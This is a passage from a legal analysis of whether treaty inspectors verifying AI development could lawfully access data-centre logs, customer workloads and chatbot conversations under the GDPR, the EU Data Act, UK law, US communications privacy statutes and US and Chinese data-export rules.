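- **Core principles:** inspectors may use conversations only to check compliance with the treaty, and must delete them by a fixed date.
- **Individual rights:** a user can find out whether the sample included her chats and can enforce her rights, subject to any lawful period of secrecy.
- **Onward sharing:** inspectors may not pass records to their police, intelligence services or companies without further conditions.
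- **Sensitive data:** records about health, politics or religion get extra protection, for example by letting fewer people see them.
- **Supervision and redress:** an independent body oversees the inspectors, and people can complain to someone the inspectors do not control.

The onward sharing clause is the hardest to make credible. A rival state's official might sincerely promise to keep the conversations confidential, but her country's law could oblige her to give them to its intelligence service. The EDPB notes that, under the CJEU's case law, an exporter that cannot guarantee essentially equivalent protection must ultimately suspend or stop the transfer. A well-drafted clause would therefore not be enough if the recipient's law overrode it. An international organisation with its own staff and secure premises would be in a stronger position than a team of officials who return to their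 ministries after each visit.

Article 46(3)(b) allows a less formal alternative, an administrative arrangement between public authorities. It does not have to be legally binding, but it must give people enforceable and effective rights, and the national data protection authority must authorise it. A private company cannot be a party, so an Irish authority would collect the logs under Irish law and then transfer them to the Inspectorate.

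Going through an Irish authority has several advantages, even under a binding treaty. The companies would disclose data only within Ireland, to a body with clear powers over them. The authority could reject excessive requests and remove customers' contact names. If it altered the logs to protect an Irish data centre, the cryptographic string that the company had handed over earlier would reveal the change. However, the authority could still cause delay. It would also learn which records the inspectors wanted, and the other states would have to trust it not to warn anyone.

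If an intelligence agency collected the records, the GDPR might not apply when the agency exchanged them with other authorities. The EDPB observes that authorities usually exchange data among themselves for law enforcement and national security, and that such exchanges fall outside the GDPR. Member states could be tempted to classify AI inspections this way. But by the reasoning of *Privacy International*, the GDPR would still cover the developer's disclosure to the agency. Using an intelligence agency for routine audits would also probably make companies less willing to cooperate.

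### The public interest exception

Article 49 allows transfers in specific situations when there is neither an adequacy decision nor appropriate safeguards. The exception most relevant to AI inspections, Article 49(1)(d), permits transfers necessary for important reasons of public interest. Article 49(4), like Article 6(3), requires the public interest to have a basis in EU law or in the member state law that governs the controller.

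Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2018*, an international agreement can indicate a public interest if it recognises a certain objective and provides for cooperation to pursue it, as long as the EU or its member states are parties. A foreign investigation does not qualify merely because it serves an aim that Europeans share in the abstract. For a company in Dublin, an AI treaty that Ireland had joined would be good evidence of a public interest, but a treaty between only the United States and China would be little help.

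The public interest exception is weaker for repeated transfers. The GDPR's preamble limits some exceptions, such as the one for legal claims, to occasional transfers, but not the public interest exception. The 2018 guidelines nevertheless say that exporters cannot use it for large-scale, systematic transfers, because an exception must not become the rule. The EDPB wants exporters to put Article 46 safeguards in place for transfers that are part of normal practice. In 2025, *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* repeated that exporters must read Article 49 restrictively and that it mainly concerns occasional, non-repetitive activities.

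Whether a transfer meets Article 49(1)(d) would therefore depend heavily on how the treaty organises inspections. If power readings suggested that the developer ran a large undeclared model during one week in March, a single transfer of that week's records to resolve the suspicion would have a fair chance of qualifying. Transferring a random sample of conversations every month probably would not qualify, because it would be a permanent monitoring programme. Routine sampling is what deters cheating, but if the treaty relied on this exception alone, transfers would be lawful mainly when inspectors already had a reason for suspicion.

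Even a single transfer must be necessary, and it would not be if an automated re-run in Ireland could settle the question. The exception also does nothing to protect data after they arrive, so a user whose chats reached a rival government would depend on that government's goodwill. For this reason alone, the drafters would do better to negotiate safeguards than to rely on the exception.

As a last resort, Article 49 also allows a transfer for a company's own compelling legitimate interests. The transfer must not be repetitive and may concern only a limited number of people, and the company has to inform the data protection authority and the people concerned. Ten thousand conversations could easily involve ten thousand users, as well as anyone they mentioned, so this exception could at most cover a few records.

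### Customer workloads and the Data Act

Many customer workloads contain no personal data. A chip designer's simulations or a bank's trading code may be very valuable to a rival state, but the GDPR does not restrict their export. The EU's Data Act, a 2023 regulation that has applied since September 2025, partly fills this gap. Article 32 binds providers of data processing services, including cloud companies, and protects the non-personal data they hold in the EU.

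The first paragraph, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 7 (Art. 32)*, requires these providers to take all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures against "international and third-country governmental access" that would conflict with EU or national law, such as trade secrets law. The word "international" suggests that the duty covers an international Inspectorate as well as foreign governments, which would make it wider than Article 48 of the GDPR. A cloud company that installed network taps for inspectors would have to make sure the taps did not unlawfully expose customers' secrets.

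The second paragraph closely follows Article 48. A foreign order to give access to the data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement with the EU or a member state. Where no agreement exists and obeying the order might break European law, the third paragraph permits access only if the foreign legal system requires the order to give reasons, to be proportionate and to be specific, for instance by linking it to particular suspects or infringements. The company must also be able to object before a foreign court that has the power to take European legal interests into account. An order for a random audit would name no suspect or infringement, so it would probably not be specific enough.

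The cloud company can ask a national authority for an opinion on whether the conditions are met. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, it must ask if it thinks the request may affect the national security or defence interests of the EU or its member states. The company may refuse the request if the authority does not reply within a month or finds that the conditions are not met. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, helps cloud providers obtain these opinions, according to its *International governmental access to data*. Without a treaty, inspectors could wait a month before seeing any of a defence supplier's workload.

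A treaty in force with Ireland would remove most of these obstacles, but the company must still supply only the minimum amount of data permissible. It must also tell the customer about a foreign authority's request before it complies, except where secrecy is needed for law enforcement. Checking compliance with a treaty is not obviously law enforcement, so a customer suspected of secret training would receive a warning. Irish law could forbid such a warning under the GDPR, but it cannot override a duty in the Data Act, which is EU law. That duty refers only to requests from authorities of non-EU countries, so an inspection through an Irish authority, or possibly by an international organisation, would not require a warning.

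In the Irish case, Article 32 of the Data Act protects the business customers' workloads in Class 3 where they contain no personal data. It also covers the cloud company's power readings and customer lists, because it applies to any non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Disclosing power readings is unlikely to conflict with any European law, but a list of 400 customers and their job sizes might reveal trade secrets. When a customer has encrypted its files, the cloud company cannot tell which contain personal data, so the safest course is to comply with both the GDPR and the Data Act.

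The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws proposed in November 2025, would revise both the Data Act and the GDPR, so their wording may change. Osborne Clarke's *Data Act* (2025) shows how the Act would read under the proposal, which keeps safeguards against unlawful third-party access to non-personal data. MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus* describes the result as a GDPR-like scheme for non-personal data.

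According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, other amendments would make it easier for firms that hold data from connected devices to refuse requests that might expose trade secrets to entities linked to countries with weak legal protection. These amendments would not govern inspections of data centres, but they suggest that lawmakers are unwilling to relax the limits on foreign access. In June, the European Parliament's committees proposed more oversight provisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The present wording of Article 32 applies until Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on a final text.

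### The United Kingdom

An inspection in London would follow somewhat looser rules. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but without Article 48. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, ministers may approve transfers to a country or international organisation if its standard of protection is "not materially lower" than the UK's, whereas the EU requires essential equivalence. If a transfer relies on safeguards instead, the exporter must conclude, acting reasonably and proportionately, that the arrangement meets the same test. The Act also lets ministers recognise treaties the UK has ratified as a basis for processing personal data, so they could add an AI treaty without a new act of parliament.

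However, foreign inspectors could not easily avoid the EU's limits by obtaining European logs through the UK. Digital Watch's *EU renews UK data adequacy decisions until 2031* reports that the Commission has renewed the adequacy decisions that let personal data move freely from the EU to the UK. Agence Europe's *EDPB finds new UK data protection framework compliant* reports that, before the renewal, the EDPB asked the Commission to monitor UK ministers' new power to change the transfer rules and criticised limitations in the new test. If the UK began passing Europeans' conversations to inspectors from countries without adequate protection, the Commission would have a reason to reconsider its decisions.

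## US communications privacy law and AI prompts

Even if an Irish law met every European condition, the companies might still be unable to comply with it, because the cloud company is American and the developer may be too. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 (SCA), in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, prohibits many communications and computing companies from disclosing what their customers write or store. A lawful ground under the GDPR is no defence to a claim under the SCA. The Act bans disclosure of contents to "any person or entity" and lists nine exceptions, none of which mentions inspectors or international organisations.

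It is unsettled whether the ban applies to data stored abroad. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that American investigators could not use an SCA warrant to obtain emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Congress overturned that result in the CLOUD Act of 2018, but only for demands by US authorities. A company could therefore argue that the ban does not apply when an Irish subsidiary discloses data in Dublin, though few lawyers would want to rely on that argument to disclose 10,000 conversations. The SCA clearly applies if the inspectors make the same requests at the cloud company's site in Texas.

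### Which AI companies the Act covers

The SCA covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive electronic communications, as an email company does. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. When Congress defined this second category in 1986, it had in mind firms that processed other businesses' records on their own computers. One company can be both, and a court looks at what the company was doing with the particular communication.

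The cloud company is a remote computing service, both for its 400 business customers and for the developer. The developer's API, through which other firms' software sends prompts to its models, also fits the definition because the developer processes text on those firms' behalf. The definition covers only services offered to the public, so the ban does not apply to a bank that runs a chatbot on its own machines for its own staff.

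A public chatbot seems to be both kinds of provider. It stores and processes what people type, and it lets them send and receive messages, although a machine writes the replies. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a law firm's account of a 2026 privacy conference, panellists agreed that many AI chatbots probably fit both definitions, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the definitions are technical and outdated. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* lists OpenAI with Google, Meta and Verizon among the companies covered. A ruling that chatbots fall outside the definitions could have effects well beyond inspections. Pervaiz (2026) notes in *The Stored Communications Act at 40* that the same definitions shape Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which US agencies collect foreigners'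 communications from American companies.

### Prompts and outputs as protected contents

The contents of a communication include any information about its substance, purport or meaning. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts clearly qualify. For more than 20 years, American courts have treated the data that pass between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. They have disagreed more about which of those data are contents, but search queries and what people enter in web forms have qualified. A prompt is much like a search query, but longer and usually more revealing. Pfefferkorn considers the model's reply just as easy to classify as contents, whether it is text, images or video.

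She also cites the surveillance law specialists Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, who reach the same conclusion from the legislative history. In their view, a communication can have contents "even if there is no second party or communicant". Their reading would also protect files that a business uploads to a cloud server without meaning to send them to anybody.

Federal investigators also seem to think the SCA applies to AI companies. In 2025 a Homeland Security Investigations agent obtained a warrant that required OpenAI to identify the user behind a known prompt and reply. The application cited the SCA's rules on contents and on customer records. Pfefferkorn reads this as a concession that the Act applies to AI companies, but she admits that the agent may just have copied the wording from an earlier application for emails. The FBI later used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI,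 the developer of the chatbot Grok. That warrant is sealed, so the public can't check which law it cited. OpenAI's policy is to give content to law enforcement only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent.

Warrants are poorly suited to routine inspections. A judge must find a fair probability that a search will turn up evidence of a crime, and inspectors drawing a random sample of 10,000 conversations have no suspect. Only US federal and state authorities can compel disclosure under section 2703, so a foreign official would need an American agency to apply on her behalf. If Congress made it a crime to violate the treaty, the agency could seek a warrant against a developer it already suspected, for example after a suspicious power reading. This would not help with monthly audits.

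The text of section 2703 lets authorities demand some content with only a subpoena or a lesser court order if they notify the customer. On some readings, this includes anything more than 180 days old. Inspectors would be unwise to rely on this provision, because a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, requires a warrant for stored emails. Large companies have insisted on warrants for content ever since. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose replacing the current scheme with a single warrant requirement.

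A more serious doubt about whether the Act protects prompts is that the developer may itself be a party to the chat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, the Act does not apply to government access to records held by a party to the communication. The Act does not stop a shop from sharing a letter that a customer sends it, and a developer could argue that it is likewise the addressee of every prompt. In 2001 a federal court in New York accepted a similar argument about websites, whose consent defeated claims that an advertising company had unlawfully intercepted their visitors' communications.

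The argument is weaker for a chatbot than for a shop. People generally use a chatbot as a tool for drafting, searching or thinking, and no employee of the developer expects to read what they type. The argument has little force for API traffic, because the developer's customer is the firm that built the product, and the developer processes the text for that firm. But no appeals court appears to have decided who the addressee of a prompt is, and the answer could determine whether the developer needs anyone else's consent to disclose its log.

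### Snap v. Superior Court

A San Diego murder case has raised a different doubt. Adrian Pina is accused of killing his brother Samuel in 2021. Pina's lawyers subpoenaed Snap and Meta for two years of Samuel's posts and messages, hoping to show that Samuel was violent. Both companies replied that the SCA prohibited them from disclosing the contents.

*Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024) partly concerned section 2702(a)(2)(B). This bars a remote computing service from disclosing communications that it holds "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the customer, if it is not authorised to access them to provide any other services. Snap's and Meta's terms let them use people's content for much more, such as choosing advertisements and developing new products, and the California Court of Appeal held that this took the companies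 outside the ban. It reached the same result for electronic communication services, where the ban protects only messages in "electronic storage", meaning temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage for backup. Snap and Meta stored messages for those reasons, but they also kept them for their own business purposes.

Under this judgment, the SCA would not stop an AI developer from disclosing consumers' chats if it trains its models on them, because it would be using the chats for its own purposes. Business customers' prompts would stay protected if their contracts rule out training. This would be a strange result, since the SCA would let the developer give inspectors a consumer's account of his divorce but not a company's draft press release. The judges stressed that a provider outside the ban is still bound by its agreements with users, so the developer would have to keep the promises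 in its privacy policy.

Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, argue that the judges misread the Act. (Salgado consults for Meta and others, but did not represent Meta in this case.) They point out that the definition of backup storage does not require backup to be the only purpose, and that two federal appeals courts have held that it covers messages kept so that users can return to them. They also regard scanning messages for malware, or even to select advertisements, as processing. Under the court's reasoning, the ban on disclosure could stop applying altogether to an email company that checked attachments for viruses. The digital rights group EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla supported the companies in a brief to the California Supreme Court.

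The critics have the better argument about backup storage. A chatbot's history page exists so that people can reopen old conversations, and it still serves that purpose when the developer also trains on them. The court's reading of section 2702(a)(2)(B) is harder to dismiss. Checking a prompt for signs of a weapons project is arguably part of the processing a customer signs up for, but training a future model on it is less clearly a service to that customer.

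The California Supreme Court granted review in September 2024 and has not yet decided the case. The judgment under review has no binding force in the meantime. According to At the Lectern's *The court's docket still has some old undecided cases* (2026), the court received a supplemental brief in August 2026 but by September 8 had not yet sent the letter that precedes oral argument. Its decision will not bind federal courts, which have the last word on a federal statute.

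Meanwhile, a cautious developer will treat every chat as protected, because wrongly withholding a conversation will probably lead to a dispute with the inspectors, while the people affected by a wrongful disclosure can sue. The SCA sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each person entitled to recover, although some courts first require proof of actual harm. Wrongly disclosing a sample of 10,000 users' chats could therefore cost $10 million before legal fees.

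Logs kept only for inspectors may need separate treatment. Suppose a user deletes a chat and the developer keeps a copy because the treaty requires one. The developer no longer holds the text as the user's backup, or to provide her with storage, so on a literal reading neither ban protects the copy. Deleting a conversation would then make it easier to disclose, an odd result that a judge might reject, but the treaty's drafters should settle the question.

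### Exceptions for contents

Section 2702(b) lists the circumstances in which a provider may disclose the contents of communications. One is consent, which is far more useful to inspectors under this section than under the GDPR. Either the sender or a recipient can consent, and a remote computing service can also rely on its subscriber's consent. The section does not require consent from other people mentioned in the text, whereas under the GDPR a user cannot consent for them.

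The cloud company could therefore ask each of its 400 customers for permission to show inspectors their workloads. A customer that was secretly training a forbidden model would presumably refuse, but inspectors would then at least know to look at that customer more closely. The developer can consent to the disclosure of whatever it stores on the cloud company's machines, but it must also respect its users' rights in their chats.

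Asking every chatbot user separately would spoil a random sample, so developers would probably write consent into their terms of service. The House of Representatives' 1986 report on the legislation, which the California Court of Appeal quotes, supports treating users as having consented if a service's disclosure rules are spelled out and available to them. But vague terms might fail. In 2013 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Google had unlawfully intercepted emails by scanning them for advertising, because its terms had not made the practice clear. A clause about sharing data "where appropriate" would be a weak basis for sending chats to a foreign government, and it would be much stronger if it named the Inspectorate and explained that its staff might read a random sample. Developers would have to bring the clause to the attention of existing users as well as new ones.

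Under section 2702(b), a provider "may divulge" contents, so valid consent permits disclosure but does not require it. A developer could refuse to disclose them to inspectors even if every user had validly consented.

A provider may also disclose contents when this is necessarily incident to providing the service or to protecting its own rights or property. That covers sending evidence of a break-in to a security contractor. It might also cover outside auditors hired to test the provider's systems, if they work under its control. The exception fits treaty inspectors less well, because they work for someone else and a chatbot can answer questions without them. The provider might argue that it would lose its licence, which is valuable property, if it refused an inspection. If courts accepted this argument, any government could create an exception to the SCA by threatening to punish companies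 that obeyed it.

In an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury, a provider may disclose related communications to a "governmental entity". A developer that found a user planning to release a pathogen could therefore tell the FBI at once. It could not use this exception to tell a foreign or international Inspectorate, because section 2711(4) defines a governmental entity as a federal or state body of the United States. Another exception lets a provider give a law enforcement agency the contents of communications that the provider obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. Chats found in a planned audit would probably not count as obtained inadvertently, but the developer could report such a chat to the police if an engineer came across it while fixing a fault.

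### Foreign orders under the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act added the exception that looks most suitable. It lets a provider disclose contents to a foreign government in response to that government's own order, if the country has an executive agreement with the United States. The US attorney general must first certify to Congress that the agreement meets the conditions in section 2523. The United States had reached agreements with Britain and Australia by 2024. Officials of those countries can approach American companies directly, without asking the Justice Department to obtain a warrant.

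These agreements were designed for police work, and several of the conditions rule out routine inspection:

- An order must concern serious crime, such as terrorism. A check on whether a developer has declared all its models usually does not.
- It must identify a specific person, account, device or similar target, and rest on credible facts. A random sample identifies nobody until a computer has drawn it.
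- The foreign government may not target Americans or people in the United States, who would supply many of the chats in a Texas log.
- It may not issue an order to obtain information for a third government. Britain could not collect logs on behalf of the other states in the treaty.

The exception also covers only a "foreign government", so an international organisation could not use it. A rival of the United States could not expect an agreement either, because partner countries must respect human rights and the rule of law. The attorney general has to review each determination every five years. Pell and Salgado see these requirements as a way to encourage other governments to improve their surveillance laws. They may be hardest to meet for the states that most need to inspect one another under an AI treaty.

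The CLOUD Act gives treaty drafters a model because it lets foreign officials receive the contents of communications directly from American companies, subject to conditions on the country, the purpose and the target. A law on AI inspections would need different conditions, since inspectors would be checking the company's conduct rather than investigating a suspect among its users.

### Customer records and the "governmental entity"

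The rules are much looser for non-content records, such as customers' names, login times and the size of their jobs. Section 2702(a)(3) prohibits a provider from knowingly giving such records to a "governmental entity", which means only US authorities. The SCA does not stop providers from selling or giving these records to other companies or, on the same reading, from giving them to a foreign Inspectorate.

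The result is close to absurd for a mixed team of inspectors. The cloud company could give its list of 400 customers to a Chinese official but not, without a further legal basis, to an American official on the same team. It could not avoid the ban by giving the list to the Chinese official and expecting her to share it with her American colleague, because a court might well decide that the company had knowingly disclosed it to both.

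The CLOUD Act added an exception to section 2702(c) that lets providers give customer records to a foreign government under an executive agreement. This suggests that Congress thought the ban covered foreign governments, since the exception would otherwise be unnecessary. A company challenged over its customer list would still have the stronger argument, because courts normally follow a statutory definition even when this makes another provision redundant. American providers have also long given some non-content records directly to foreign police. Still, a judge troubled by a rival government collecting Americans' login times could cite the exception to rule against the company.

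US officials can obtain customer records with the customer's consent or through legal process. Under section 2703(c), an administrative subpoena authorised by statute is enough for names, addresses, session times and payment details. For other records, an agency generally needs a court order based on specific facts relevant to a criminal investigation. A law implementing the treaty could authorise subpoenas for the basic details, but job sizes and chip-hours might not be among them.

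Sending records through a national authority makes inspections easier in Ireland but would make them harder in Texas, at least for non-content records, because an American agency is the one recipient that section 2702(a)(3) clearly covers. A treaty that required every state to collect records through its own authorities would therefore need a specific exemption in US law. Apart from the SCA, another US rule limits foreign access by restricting bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China and several other countries.

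### Network taps and the Wiretap Act

The SCA protects stored communications, and the Wiretap Act of 1968 protects communications in transit. Congress extended the Wiretap Act to electronic communications in 1986. Anyone who intentionally intercepts the contents of a communication can go to prison for up to five years, and courts can award victims $10,000 or more each. A tap in Texas would have to comply with the Act, but courts generally hold that it does not apply to interceptions carried out abroad, so a tap in Ireland would raise mainly European and Irish legal questions.

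During training, the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose should rarely cause trouble under the Wiretap Act. The developer's machines exchange data with each other and nobody outside the company is sending a message, so the developer is the party at both ends and can consent to the tap.

Taps on a model in use are riskier, because they can pick up users' prompts. The developer could argue that a prompt has reached its destination once it enters the data centre, and that only the results of internal calculations travel between the chips. Much of that traffic does consist of numbers that no inspector could read unaided. But in 2005 the full bench of a federal appeals court held that an email company's acquisition of messages could count as interception even while its own machines were briefly storing them on the way to delivery. A court could easily take the same view of a prompt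 on its way to the chip that will answer it. If inspectors can reconstruct what users typed from the numbers they collect, they will find it difficult to deny that they have acquired the contents of users' communications.

Automating the tap may not help either. Some courts treat the act of recording as the interception, whether or not anyone later listens.

The provider exception lets a company's employees and agents intercept communications when this is a necessary incident to providing the service or protecting the company's rights or property. Engineers can use it to trace a fault or an intruder. A tap installed only to satisfy a treaty meets neither condition, for the same reasons as under the SCA. The exception is narrower for services that carry human speech, which companies may monitor at random only for mechanical or quality checks. This limit might affect voice chatbots.

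Consent is again the better route. Federal law normally requires it from only one party to the communication. If the developer is a party to its users' chats, its own consent could be enough. If it isn't, it needs consent from its users or, for API traffic, from the firms that send the prompts or those firms' customers. The cloud company only carries the data and cannot consent for anyone. California and several other states require consent from every party to at least some communications, so a developer serving the whole country would in practice need clear terms that users have accepted.

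Inspectors could try to avoid contents by recording only the source, destination and size of each message. A separate part of the 1986 legislation, on devices known as pen registers, generally requires a court order to collect addressing information live. It makes exceptions when a provider is running or protecting its service and when users consent. A 2026 report published by Lawfare proposes raising the standard for these orders to match the one for comparable stored records. A tap that measured only the total traffic on a cable would probably collect no addressing information and so avoid the court order requirement.

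### Health data in customer workloads

If a hospital trains a model on its patients' files in Texas, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies as well as the SCA. HIPAA's privacy rule covers most healthcare providers and insurers, along with the "business associates" that handle identifiable health data for them. A cloud company that stores such data is a business associate even if the hospital has encrypted the files and kept the key. It may disclose them only as its contract with the hospital allows or as the law requires. The hospital can disclose files without patients' permission for certain purposes, including supervision of the health system and intelligence work by authorised federal officials, but disclosure to an AI Inspectorate does not clearly fit any of these purposes. The exception most likely to apply is the one for disclosures required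 by law, which needs a duty that a court could enforce against the hospital or the cloud company. A subscriber's consent under the SCA does not replace a patient's authorisation under HIPAA, so the hospital cannot consent on its patients' behalf. HIPAA does not protect people who describe their illnesses to an ordinary chatbot, because the developer is not their doctor or insurer and does not work for either.

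### What a new exception would need

Without new legislation, the results for an inspection in Texas depend on who receives the records as well as on what they contain.

| Class | Foreign or international inspectors | US officials on the same team |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Power readings, chip counts and chip-hours | The SCA allows it | Allowed for the site as a whole; figures for a named customer need consent or legal process |
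| 2. Customer identities and job sizes | Probably allowed | Consent, a subpoena for basic details or a court order |
| 3. Code, training data and customer workloads | The developer may disclose its own material; the cloud company needs the customer's consent | The same, or a warrant |
| 4. Conversations | Valid consent, unless a court finds the chats unprotected | Valid consent or a warrant |

Training data in Class 3 can include old chats. A developer that copies them into a training set is using them for its own purposes, so the SCA probably protects the copies less than it protects the same text in the inference log. The developer may therefore face fewer obstacles under the SCA if inspectors want to repeat part of a training run than if they ask for users' latest conversations.

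For Class 4, Congress would have to add an exception to the SCA unless the developers could rely entirely on consent. A treaty might create one without further legislation in some circumstances, but a statute would be clearer. The core of it could read:

> A provider shall disclose to a designated inspector the contents and customer records specified in a verification order. A federal court may issue such an order only to check compliance with the Agreement, and shall state in the order the sample size, the period covered and the deletion date. No recipient may use the material for any other purpose.

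The word "shall" matters because the existing exceptions only permit disclosure. The definition of "designated inspector" would have to include foreign officials, staff of an international organisation and US officials. Otherwise, the American member of the team would again be the only one who could not see the customer list. The order should cover both contents and customer records, which sections 2702(b) and (c) treat separately. Requiring a court order would also help the companies, because the SCA gives them a defence if they rely on one in good faith.

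Congress would need to define the data as well as the people. It could remove the doubt raised by *Snap* by stating that prompts, outputs and copies kept for inspection are contents, whatever else the provider does with them. Pell and Salgado propose a definition of "processing services" suited to modern computing, which the drafters could adapt. Congress would also have to allow taps by amending the Wiretap Act and the pen register rules, override stricter state laws, and require hospitals and their cloud providers to comply so that HIPAA's exception applied.

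A US court would have little power to enforce the deletion date or the ban on other uses against a foreign official who had already taken the conversations out of the country. Congress might therefore require inspectors to read them only in the United States.

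## US and Chinese limits on foreign access to data

The Stored Communications Act treats Norwegian and Chinese inspectors alike, but other laws depend on which country an inspector works for. Since April 2025, the US Justice Department has restricted deals that give six countries, including China, access to Americans' sensitive data. China requires companies to get official approval before they give foreign law enforcement bodies any data stored in the country. An inspection team with both Chinese and American members would face both sets of rules.

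### What the US rule covers

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) created the American rule, Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It is meant to stop hostile governments from acquiring data they could use for blackmail, espionage or tracking soldiers. In July 2026, eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern* listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also applies to "covered persons", who include those governments' employees, foreigners living mainly in those countries, and companies headquartered there or at least half owned by such people or governments.

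Nationality alone does not make someone a covered person. A Chinese citizen who lives in Geneva and works for an international Inspectorate would not normally be one, but an official on loan from a ministry in Beijing would be.

For most data, the rule applies only above a certain volume, added up over 12 months of covered dealings between the same two parties.

| Type of data | Applies above | Where inspectors might find it |
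|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people | A genetics company's workload |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people | A drug developer's workload |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | Training data for face recognition |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices | A delivery firm's workload |
| Health data | 10,000 people | Patient files, chats about symptoms |
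| Financial data | 10,000 people | Bank statements that users upload |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with an IP address | 100,000 people | Account records |

The thresholds count only American people and devices, and for this purpose "American" people include permanent residents and anyone else in the United States. If a dataset contains several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. There is no minimum for location data from certain sensitive government sites, or for sensitive data that a party markets as belonging to US government staff.

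The American rule covers bulk data even if it is anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) explains that hostile governments can still use large anonymised datasets to identify people. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer could anonymise a sample of chats well enough to satisfy a European regulator and still have to count it under the American rule. A recording from a network tap would also count, even if the Chinese inspectors had no key to decrypt it.

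The rule does not cover power readings, which do not relate to individuals, or business contact details linked only to other contact details, which are not covered identifiers. It also excludes text freely available on the web, which makes up much of a typical training set. But the rule can still apply to a trained model that reproduces private data. One of the Department of Justice's examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the health records used to train it. A company that knows or should know this may not sell Chinese customers access to the chatbot. The same reasoning could apply to the checkpoints that inspectors need to repeat part of a training run.

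A developer might argue that chats are exempt as "information or informational materials", a term covered in eCFR's *Information or informational materials*. The Department of Justice limits this exemption to expressive works, such as films and publications, and does not extend it to a dataset that a company compiles to a customer's specifications. A sample of chats drawn on inspectors' instructions looks more like such a dataset than a film. The developer would have a better argument under the rule's exclusion for personal communications that transfer nothing of value, although that definition mentions post, telegraph and telephone and was probably not written with conversations between people and machines in mind.

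### Is an inspection a covered transaction?

The rule covers a disclosure, however large, only if it involves data brokerage or a vendor, employment or investment agreement. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal, and the rule bans it outright with the six countries. It allows the other three kinds of deal under strict security conditions, unless they involve bulk genomic or similar biological data.

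An ordinary treaty inspection does not seem to be any of these. The inspectors pay nothing, and the developer hires nobody and sells no shares. In an example from the Department of Justice, an American researcher shares bulk biological data with a colleague in a country of concern while co-writing a paper. The rule does not apply because no money or other valuable consideration changes hands. If a Chinese university funded the work with a grant that required the American to share the data, the sharing would be prohibited brokerage. The department adds that researchers "or others" may share data under the rule when they receive nothing in return.

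Two passages in the same document make this less certain. When a commenter asked about drug regulators in countries of concern, who sometimes inspect full clinical trial records, the department replied that its exemption for drug approvals generally covers such inspections, but generally not access to bulk data that identifies Americans. This suggests that a regulator's unpaid inspection can be a covered transaction. The department also takes a broad view of payment, and thinks that experience gained from unpaid board service can count as consideration. If a treaty let only inspected companies sell their models in China, a suspicious official could describe the inspection as a trade of data for market access.

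The text still favours the inspectors, because the four kinds of deal are commercial and a company that opens its logs under a treaty obligation is not trading in them. But the treaty's drafters could easily lose this advantage, for example by requiring each developer to pay a Chinese state laboratory a fee to test its logs, which would look like a vendor agreement.

Under such an agreement, a company would have to meet federal security requirements designed to keep covered persons away from the data, run a written compliance programme, commission an independent audit every year and keep full records for at least ten years (White & Case, 2026). In July, Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) were still preparing companies for the audit and certification requirements in *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule*. The security requirements would let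 the laboratory work with data that it could not decrypt or link to anyone, but if the bulk threshold had been passed, it could not read 10,000 chats in plain text.

### Exemptions for official business and treaties

If an inspection did count as a covered transaction, two exemptions could still permit it. The first is for official US government business. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations, it covers the work of federal employees and contractors, any authorised activity of a federal agency, and transactions under a grant, contract or other agreement with the US government. An inspection led by an American agency, with Chinese officials present under its authority, would fit well. An inspection that a developer accepted under an agreement with the Commerce Department might also fit, as long as the agreement specifically covered showing data to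 the Chinese officials.

The second exemption covers transactions that federal law requires or authorises, or that take place under an international agreement to which the United States is a party. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation lists several agreements with China, on customs, criminal investigations, tax and scientific cooperation. The list only gives examples, so an AI treaty would not have to be added to it to qualify. Several of the listed agreements never went to the Senate as treaties, which suggests an agreement made by the president alone could also qualify.

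A vague agreement might not be enough, because the Department of Justice does not accept trade agreements that merely promote the flow of data between countries. An AI agreement would avoid this objection if it required named sites to show specified records to inspectors, but not if it only promised "transparency". Because of the exemption for federal law, Congress could also solve both problems at once by enacting the proposed exception to the Stored Communications Act, provided that its definition of a designated inspector included officials from countries of concern.

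The attorney general can also license a transaction, either for one applicant or for a class of people. The Department of Justice can change or revoke a licence at any time. A licence does not excuse a company from laws that other agencies administer, and it would not stop users from suing under the Stored Communications Act.

### The 2024 act on data brokers

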